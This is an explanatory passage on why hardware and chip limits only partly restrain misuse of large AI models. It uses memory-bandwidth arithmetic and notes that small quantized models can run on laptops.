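A patient user may not need AI chips. Suppose the model uses 32 billion of its parameters for each word. At one byte each, the computer has to read 32 gigabytes of weights per word. An ordinary server with enough memory, reading 400 gigabytes a second, could produce at most about 12 words a second. That is too slow to run thousands of automated attacks at once, but fast enough for one person asking questions.

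Hardware limits therefore protect better against misuse that requires more computing. Searching millions of lines of code for flaws could take many servers weeks, so a shortage of chips would slow it down. Getting advice on a dangerous experiment might take only a few conversations, and so little computing.

The limit mostly doesn't apply to smaller models. One with 30 billion parameters, stored in 4 bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming card or a good laptop. Officials can't realistically track everyone who owns such a machine. These models are weaker than the largest ones of the same date, but developers keep improving them, partly by distilling larger models into them. Within a few years, a model running on a laptop may have abilities that require a $550,000 server today.
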